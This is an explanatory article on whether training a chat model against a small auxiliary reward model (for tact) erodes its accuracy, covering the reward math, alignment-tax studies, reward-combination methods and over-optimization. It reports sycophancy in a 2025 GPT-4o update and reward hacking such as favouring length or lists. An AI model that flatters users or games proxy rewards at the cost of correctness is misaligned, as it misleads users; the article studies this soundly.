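# Whether adding an auxiliary reward model harms a preference-tuned language model, and how the harm is measured

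## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Chat assistants are language models that developers have trained further, partly on judgments about which of two responses is better. After that training, a developer often wants to add another quality. Suppose a company's chat model answers chemistry questions well but breaks bad news clumsily. The company wants the model to be more tactful without getting worse at chemistry. A common proposal is to train a second, small model that scores responses for tact, and then train the chat model further so that its responses score higher. People who propose this tend to assure the developer that the chat model will keep its knowledge and its performance on other tasks.

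Whether they survive depends on which step changes the chat model and how.

### From pretraining to preference tuning

In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The model learns most of its chemistry at this stage. The result, called the base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Two models completed it, and both correctly named George W. Bush. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, then ran on into stray web text, including a remark that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

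In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate good answers to questions, using the same next-word objective as in pretraining. Preference tuning follows, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard version. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. People find it easier to compare responses than to write expert answers. Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

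To get from "this one is better" to a number, they usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising the average of

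$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the comparisons, with $y_w$ the response the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. If the reward model puts the chosen response one point ahead, the loss on that pair is about 0.31. If it puts the chosen response one point behind, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores the other way.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no predicted preference, so a tact score of 4 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

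In the last stage, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model against these scores. Researchers now call the language model the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes small updates because one large update from a noisy estimate can destroy the model, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

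There is a second restraint, in the objective itself:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. The KL divergence measures, in nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty may well protect the model's chemistry ability too, but neither reason concerns chemistry, so this needs to be tested.

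A model that has gone through these steps is a preference-tuned model. Developers now add to this classic recipe. The RLHF Book lists a further stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and large developers train against several reward signals at once. The proposed auxiliary reward model is another such signal, added alongside or after the main preference training to target one additional quality.

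### What adding a reward model changes

Taken literally, adding a reward model to a language model does not change the language model, because the two are separate networks. Developers often build the reward model from a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with an extra layer on top that outputs the score, but training the copy leaves the original's weights unchanged. If a company trained a reward model to score tact and stored it next to its chat model, the chat model would answer chemistry questions exactly as it did before.

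The company could even use the scorer without changing the language model's weights. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) steers language models in a related way, using reward models with 66 million to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) to score partial responses during generation. This selection can still harm the user, since a tactful wrong answer may score higher than a blunt correct one, but the company can reverse the effect on responses by switching the scorer off.

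Training against the scores is different. The weights that produce tactful phrasing are largely the weights that produce everything else, so an update that makes condolences gentler can also shift the answer to a question about reaction rates, and nobody can reverse it by deleting the reward model. Any lasting harm has to come in at this step. (Direct preference optimization, the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, has no separate network to add. It applies the comparisons directly to the policy, so with that method the weights change from the start.)

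### Three claims in one

The claim that a small reward model can make a language model more tactful without reducing its knowledge or performance combines three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

One claim is that the reward model can be small, meaning that a model of, say, a billion parameters can judge the quality well enough to be worth training against. *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) trained a reward model of that size on Reddit votes. Training against a small reward model can still be a large intervention, because it can change every weight of a language model a hundred times its size.

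Another is that the new training leaves stored knowledge intact. There is a reasonable argument for this. Rafailov and colleagues distinguish what a model knows from the behaviour that developers select. For example, a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers. The RLHF Book similarly says that training after pretraining mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. If this is right, training for tact selects a manner of speaking and need not change what the model knows about chemistry.

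The remaining claim is that the training does not reduce performance on tasks, but the same argument counts against this one. If training selects behaviour, it can select against giving the right answer even when the model keeps the knowledge behind that answer.

Something like this seems to have happened in the published experiment closest to the tact case. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five chat models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations whose responses they had rewritten to be warmer without changing the content. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that the smallest, Llama-8B, lost 8.6 percentage points on MMLU. The researchers also asked open questions about facts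 and medicine, and questions that invite common falsehoods or conspiracy theories. On these, warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. As a control, they trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so the warm style caused the extra errors, not fine-tuning in general.

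A developer who tested only on MMLU and GSM8K would have reported no harm for four of the five models. The experiment shows that a gentler manner can reduce accuracy, but it used supervised fine-tuning and no reward model, so it doesn't show that reward training for tact would reduce accuracy by the same amount.

### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for capability that a model loses through training meant to make it behave better. Many papers take the term from Anthropic's 2021 work, but Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces it to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the published version of the talk, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), Christiano used it to mean everything one gives up by insisting on an AI system that tries to do what its users want, which includes more than lost test scores.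 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, later separated lost performance from the expense of the extra work and the delay before release in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Only lost performance matters for the tact proposal. Leike defined it separately for each capability, so a model can get worse at chemistry while improving at translation.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the alignment tax without any reward training. They compared the test scores of language models of different sizes with and without a long prompt containing fourteen example conversations, in which an assistant is polite and helpful. On two Python programming tests, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, models of all sizes scored slightly lower with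 the prompt, although changing the test's formatting affected scores much more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

Within months, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters against a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found "severe" alignment taxes in the small models across a wide range of tests, but the two largest models improved on every general language test except one.

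This result did a lot to settle opinion, but little of it carries over to the tact proposal. The exception was TriviaQA, a test of recalled facts, which weakens the paper as evidence that knowledge survives. The human comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, and Bai and colleagues note that this may have favoured the large models. The gain on programming was modest, and prompting the untuned model gave slightly better results. Developers also train small models on far more text now than they did in 2022, so the size at which the tax disappeared then is no guide to where it would disappear today.

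The baseline matters most. Bai and colleagues compared their tuned models with raw pretrained ones, which are poor at following instructions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to follow the test's instructions, and that gain can mask a loss elsewhere. The company with the clumsy chat model is comparing a preference-tuned model with the same model after one more round of training. Its model already has the gain from learning to follow instructions, so there is much less improvement to mask a loss.

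Later results suggest that reinforcement learning can do little harm to a model's existing abilities. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average score on multiple-choice exam questions of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after preference tuning. Scores on individual exams changed more: a chemistry olympiad paper rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, and the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared two ways of training the same base model for mathematics. On six general tests outside mathematics, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. This is encouraging, but results from training a base model on mathematics may not carry over to training a finished chat model to be tactful.

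Some people go further and argue that the tax can be negative, meaning that training a model to behave better also makes it more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post from September 2024, gives preference tuning as its main example. Preference tuning came out of safety research and made models less toxic. Every major laboratory adopted it, including some that seem to care little about safety, because it also made models far more useful. On this argument, GPT-4 is both better behaved and more capable than its base model.

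One commenter replied that preference tuning raises performance "by the metric of what people prefer". Raters reward helpfulness and good conduct together. The commenter doubted that capability would suffer if raters ignored conduct and rewarded only helpfulness, and thought it would probably improve. On that view, rewarding helpfulness produces the gain, and rewarding good conduct still reduces capability somewhat. The post's authors answered that the gap between GPT-4 and its base model goes far beyond a few refusals. This is true, but it also doesn't separate the effect of rewarding helpfulness from that of rewarding good conduct.

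Much of this dispute is about what "capable" means. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports that people significantly preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, an early preference-tuned model from OpenAI, to those of the 175-billion-parameter base model GPT-3. If capability means usefulness to the user, the smaller model was more capable, so the negative tax looks real in that sense, at least in the step from a base model to an assistant. But a rise in how much people like a model is almost no evidence that it knows more chemistry, and OpenAI found that InstructGPT got worse on some standard benchmarks.

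OpenAI encountered this difference in April 2025, when it added something very like an auxiliary reward to GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, OpenAI's tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but a few expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the ratings and released the update. The model had become sycophantic, flattering people, endorsing their doubts and fuelling their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, within days of the launch. Its early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes in the update, had weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check.

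## Combining the auxiliary reward with the existing training objective

Developers can work out part of the risk that a new reward will weaken an old one before training, because an idealized training run has an exact solution. That solution is more favourable to the tact proposal than one might expect, but real runs differ from the ideal, mostly in ways that count against it.

### The optimum of the training objective

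Let $J(\pi)$ be the KL-penalized training objective for a single prompt $x$: the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. To find the policy that maximizes it, define a new distribution by multiplying each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

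Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Put this in place of $r$ in the objective, and the reference model cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain this result as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a short version of the proof.

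If one response scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its score. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the optimum would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

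### Adding a second reward to a tuned model

Suppose the company's chat model is the exact optimum $\pi_1$ for its original preference reward $r_1$. The company now trains it on a tact reward $r_2$, with the same $\beta$ and with $\pi_1$ as the reference model. Applying the formula twice gives

$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1\, e^{r_2/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r_1/\beta}\, e^{r_2/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{(r_1 + r_2)/\beta}.$$

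This is the model the company would have reached by training on the sum of both rewards from the start. The old reward keeps its full weight, although the company never computed it in the second round and may no longer have the old reward model. The penalty term does this work, because up to a constant

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_1) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_1],$$

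so moving away from the tuned model costs exactly what the policy loses in old reward, plus the usual charge for drift.

*Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) uses the same factorization in the opposite order, with the auxiliary reward first and human preferences second, but the optimum is the same. The auxiliary reward is meant for qualities such as reading level, which developers can score automatically but preference data seldom covers.

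The choice of reference model affects the optimum. If the company used the older supervised fine-tuned model as the reference, $r_1$ would drop out of the formula and the optimum would be a tactful model with no preference tuning.

Adding the rewards together also gives only a limited guarantee that existing performance is preserved. The best policy for $r_1 + r_2$ usually scores lower on $r_1$ than the best policy for $r_1$ alone. And if the quality of chemistry answers had little effect on the original reward model's scores, keeping that model at full weight does little to preserve chemistry performance.

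### Where real training departs from the formula

Real training runs stop before they reach the optimum, and a network of fixed size may be unable to represent it. Part of the result still holds, because any tuned model is the exact optimum for some reward, namely $\beta \log(\pi_1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, provided the two models give nonzero probability to the same responses. Direct preference optimization relies on this fact. The second round adds the tact reward to this implied reward. If the preference tuning stopped halfway, the implied reward may be a weaker version of $r_1$, and the tact reward then has more influence than it would have if added to $r_1$ itself.

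The two rounds also seldom use the same $\beta$. With $\beta_1$ in the preference round and $\beta_2$ in the tact round, the result is the optimum for $r_1 + (\beta_1/\beta_2)\, r_2$, so halving $\beta$ for the tact round has the same effect as doubling the tact reward. Some recent recipes use little or no KL penalty. DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.001 for its reasoning model and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). By the additivity result, $k$ complete rounds, each with a fresh reference, are equivalent to one round at $\beta/k$, so every replacement weakens the effective penalty. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) dropped the KL term altogether when training the reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* report.

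The formula predicts that such models will collapse onto their top-scoring answers, which they avoid largely because training ends first. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a chosen distance. At the same distance, the penalty raises the reward model's score but not the answers' real quality. This makes the additivity result less reliable in practice, because the formula describes a policy trained to convergence and developers stop earlier.

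I think the most serious gap concerns prompts.

The objective is an average over the prompts in the training set, and the company measures both the reward and the KL penalty only on those prompts. A training run for tact would probably use prompts about bad news, criticism and grief. It could also change the policy's answers about reaction rates, because they depend on the same weights, but the objective would not penalize that change.

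### A three-answer example

The formula shows how rewarding tact can reduce accuracy on the training prompts themselves. Suppose a student asks why a synthesis failed, and the chat model has three possible answers. The correct answer, that the student added the water too early, has probability 0.6. A reassuring but wrong answer, that the reagent was probably old, has probability 0.3. Another wrong answer, that the student misread the thermometer, has probability 0.1. The tact reward model gives 1 to the reassuring answer and 0 to the other two.

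At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the weight of the reassuring answer by $e$, from 0.3 to about 0.815. The three weights then add up to 1.515, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities. The probability of the correct answer falls from 0.60 to about 0.40.

| $\beta$ | Correct | Reassuring, wrong | Blunt, wrong | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
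| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.00002 | 1.20 |

In this example, the correct answer is still six times as probable as the blunt wrong one, so the model has lost no knowledge of chemistry. Training has only made another wrong answer more probable.

Suppose instead that the model can phrase each of the three answers tactfully or bluntly, with even odds, and the reward model gives 1 for tactful phrasing whatever the content. At $\beta = 1$, the share of tactful responses rises from 50% to 73%, and the probability of the correct answer stays at exactly 0.60. The policy has moved 0.11 nats, almost as far as the 0.12 nats it moved in the other case, where it lost a third of its accuracy. A reward that gave every response the same score would leave the policy unchanged.

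In general, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{correct}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{wrong}\big]}.$$

For the student's question at $\beta = 1$, this ratio is 1 to 2.29. The harm on these prompts therefore depends on how the reward correlates with error, which the company can estimate before training by sampling answers to chemistry questions, marking them right or wrong, and comparing their tact scores. The warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests starting with questions in which the user states a false belief, because agreeing is then the gentlest response.

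### One reward model or two

The evidence mostly suggests that the company would not avoid the problem by training a single reward model on both kinds of judgment and letting it learn the balance itself. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the same public collection of human preferences. Some learned only from judgments of helpfulness, some only from those of harmlessness, and some from both.

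The mixed models often did worse than the specialists. On a test of whether a reward model prefers refusing a dangerous request, the harmlessness specialists were right 96% of the time and the mixed models 42%. On a test of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, the helpfulness specialists correctly preferred an answer 91% of the time, against 64% for the mixed models. On ordinary helpfulness tests the mixed models held up well. Of all the items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. (That comparison is harsh, since two specialists have two chances to be right.)

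Tanwar and Atanasova then identified the neurons most active on each kind of data. About half of these neurons were common to both specialists, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the common neurons in a mixed model lowered its performance by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons particular to one quality lowered it by about a point or less. When the researchers copied the common neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model, activity from the two specialists tended to shift its harmlessness judgments in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks the effect was close to zero. The two qualities seem to interfere with each other because they rely on the same neurons, at least in the small models tested, which came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Larger models may be able to use more separate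 neurons for each.

Human raters have a similar difficulty. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, but only 62% of the time when they gave one overall preference. A separate reward model for tact therefore looks sensible, but the company still has to combine the tact scores with the others.

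### Weighted sums

The simplest way to combine the two rewards is to add them, $r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$. In the student's case, adding a reward of 1 for correctness to the reward of 1 for tact gives the correct answer and the reassuring answer one point each. At $\beta = 1$, the correct answer then has a probability of 0.64 instead of 0.40.

Scores from different reward models have no common scale. If one model's scores span ten points and another's span half a point, the first will dominate the combined reward, so developers normalize the scores. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the policy generates several responses to the same prompt. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

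*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that it matters whether rewards are normalized before or after they are added. Suppose two responses are each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If one response scores 0 on both and the other scores 1 on only one, normalizing the totals gives −0.71 and +0.71. The values are the same if the other response scores 1 on both, so the algorithm learns nothing from the difference between one success and two. Normalizing each reward before adding gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. In the paper's experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way had up to 6.3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition test than one trained with normalized totals, and more of its responses stayed within the length limit.

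Separate normalization can amplify noise in a reward like tact, though. If eight answers to a chemistry question are almost equally tactful, dividing their tact scores by the tiny standard deviation makes the differences, which may be noise, as large as the difference between right and wrong. If all eight are correct, the correctness reward contributes nothing and the update depends on tact alone.

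Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the policy often maximizes the easier one regardless of the weights. This doesn't follow from the formula for the optimal policy, but a run that stops before reaching the optimum may have earned only the easier reward. A model presumably learns to sound tactful more easily than it learns to get more chemistry right.

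*DeepSeek-R1* contains a measured case of plain addition. During training, the model tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the developers added a language-consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the target language:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}.$$

DeepSeek added the language-consistency reward directly to the other rewards. To measure its harm, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages. The reward kept the language consistent and mathematics performance comparable, but slightly lowered performance on a programming benchmark. DeepSeek accepted that loss to keep the output readable. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a similar tradeoff in a 1.5-billion-parameter model for reasoning in many languages. When the researchers removed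 the language reward, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English.

These count as auxiliary rewards here, and they did some harm even though a word count has none of the errors of a learned reward model. The likely reason is the correlation from the three-answer example. If a model reasons best in English or in a mixture of languages, a reward for anything else favours slightly worse reasoning.

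### A sum that acts as a logical AND

In a weighted sum, a very high score for one quality can make up for a poor score in another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose transforming each score before adding:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Here $r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response that is just good enough. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the probability that a rater prefers the new response to that reference on quality $i$. If raters judge each quality of a given response independently, the product of these probabilities is the probability that the response is good on every quality, and $u$ is the logarithm of that product.

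Their example compares two responses. One has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, and the other has a 45% chance on the first quality and 99% on the second. The raw scores add to the same total, so a plain sum leaves the odds between the two responses unchanged. With the transformed sum, the comparison is between 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45, which at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of the balanced response over the other by about 1.8. The transformed reward also levels off at high scores. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference multiplies a response's odds by 10 under raw scores, but by only 1.01 after the transformation.

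Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with reward models of 220 million parameters for helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums, and its advantage was largest when the policy had moved far from the starting model. In tests on single qualities, it also made the policy less prone to habits that reward models overrate, such as formatting every answer as a list or telling the user to consult a professional.

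The method's protection for the company is limited because the AND covers only the qualities in the sum. Combining tact with general helpfulness doesn't protect the model's chemistry unless the helpfulness scorer can distinguish correct chemistry from incorrect chemistry. The method also doesn't help the student much, because none of the three answers is both correct and tactful. If the two scorers are equally confident, the correct answer and the reassuring one get the same total.

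### A constraint with a learned multiplier

Another approach is to treat one quality as a requirement. Dai and colleagues maximized a helpfulness reward $R$ on the condition that the average of a harmfulness cost $C$ stayed below a threshold. Writing $J_R$ for the expected reward and $J_C$ for the expected cost measured from that threshold, they solved

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big],$$

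where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. The multiplier $\lambda$ works as an adjustable price on harm. The algorithm raises it while the policy violates the condition and lowers it once the policy complies.

Bradley-Terry scores have no meaningful zero, which a threshold requires. Dai and colleagues therefore also had crowdworkers label each response safe or unsafe, and trained the cost model to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. A company that wanted a tactfulness threshold would need similar labels.

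Safe RLHF starts from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human raters also found the model more helpful. The paper compares the method with weighted sums at seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 also did worse than the learned multiplier. This is a little surprising because, with a KL penalty in the objective, the optimum under a constraint is also the optimum for a weighted sum with the right fixed weight. The advantage must come from adjusting the multiplier during training, or from the right weight lying between the seven tested.

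The company could instead maximize tact on condition that accuracy does not fall. For the student's question at $\beta = 1$, keeping the probability of the correct answer at 0.60 requires a multiplier of about 0.83. The probability of the reassuring answer still rises from 0.30 to 0.36, while that of the blunt wrong answer falls. But the condition applies to average accuracy, so accuracy could fall in chemistry while rising in geography. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that replace the average with stronger conditions, including one that guarantees safety with high probability.

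### Gates

A gate is stricter than a penalty because the auxiliary reward counts only if the response has first passed some other test. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes a gate that came out of a failure. After training their models on a human-preference reward, Wang, Lee and colleagues trained them to follow precise instructions, using a program that checked whether each response complied. In early experiments, the models then got worse at producing answers that people like. The program checked only the stated constraint, so a badly written summary, for example, earned full reward as long as it stayed within 300 words.

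For their dedicated reasoning models, they fixed this by bringing the preference score back behind a gate. The reward for response $o_i$ became

$$r_i = \begin{cases} R_{\mathrm{IF}}(o_i) + \sigma\big(\hat{R}_{\mathrm{RM}}(o_i)\big) & \text{if } R_{\mathrm{IF}}(o_i) = 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_{\mathrm{IF}}$ is 1 if the response passes the instruction check and 0 if it fails, and $\hat{R}_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the preference score after normalization within the group. The function $\sigma$ squeezes that score into the range from 0 to 1. A response that fails gets 0 however pleasant it is, and a response that passes gets between 1 and 2, depending on its quality. With the gate, instruction-following improved greatly and the preference benchmark fell only slightly.

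The company could replace the instruction check with a correctness check and the preference score with the tact score. The reassuring wrong answer would then receive no reward, and at $\beta = 1$ the correct answer would rise from 0.60 to between 0.80 and 0.92. Liu and colleagues also found that gating an easy reward on a harder one protected the harder reward better than giving the harder reward more weight.

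However, a gate only works when a program can check the answer, and many of the prompts where tact matters most have no such answer. Also, if every response in a group fails the check, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt, even about tact.

The score for failing must also be chosen carefully. In mathematics training, Wang, Lee and colleagues gave −1 to responses that mixed languages and 0 to wrong answers. In programming training, the −1 penalty hurt performance, so they changed it to 0. They think this was probably because every response in some groups was either wrong or in mixed languages. The wrong answers in a single language then had the highest score in the group, and training reinforced them. With a penalty of −1 for bluntness, training could likewise reinforce the chemistry model's tactful wrong answers whenever none of its answers was both correct and tactful.

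## How small the reward model can be

Weighted sums, constraints and gates all rely on the tact score being accurate. If a high score doesn't mean a tactful response, no way of combining it with other rewards will help. A small reward model is more likely to score responses inaccurately.

Ranking responses during policy training is harder than ranking the comparisons a reward model learns from. Those comparisons are fixed and often pair responses from different models, where one may be plainly better. During policy training, the reward model has to rank several responses by the same policy to the same prompt, which may differ only slightly. The policy also changes, and after a few hundred updates it may write responses unlike any in the comparisons. The reward model must still rank these correctly, without relying on features that merely accompany quality. For example, if the more tactful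 condolences in the comparisons were usually longer, a small model may learn to score length, and training will then produce very long condolences.

### Over-optimization

Training a policy for long enough against an imperfect reward model leads to over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses peaks and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this on language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgments of 90,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one and scored the results with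 the gold model.

Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning, and $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ for best-of-N sampling. (This $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the KL coefficient.) Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The constant $\alpha$ was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as they got larger. A small reward model therefore starts out about as well as a large one but reaches its peak sooner.

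The table below uses invented values, with $\alpha = 1$ throughout, to show how much this can matter.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gain with larger reward model ($\beta = 0.4$) | Gain with smaller reward model ($\beta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 1.63 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 1.12 |
| 55 | 1.47 | −0.01 |

How small the reward model can be depends on how far the company plans to train. The choice of reward model hardly matters for the first few nats. At 20 nats, the larger one is at its peak and the smaller one is well past its own, and by 55 nats all the gains from the smaller one are gone.

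Gao and colleagues attribute most of this fall in quality to responses outside the reward model's training data. For example, they note that longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond it. Random error alone would not cause the fall. They show that if the score were real quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores would select partly for noise but still raise quality on average. With equal amounts of quality and noise, half of any gain in score would be real. For quality to fall, the errors have to get worse as the policy changes.

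The number of comparisons mattered as well as the reward model's size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times didn't. The size of the policy mattered less, though they tried only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

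Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked more closely at the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. As they raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of its logarithm, at all three sizes. They also proved an upper limit on the gain $\Delta$ in a simplified setting:

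$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

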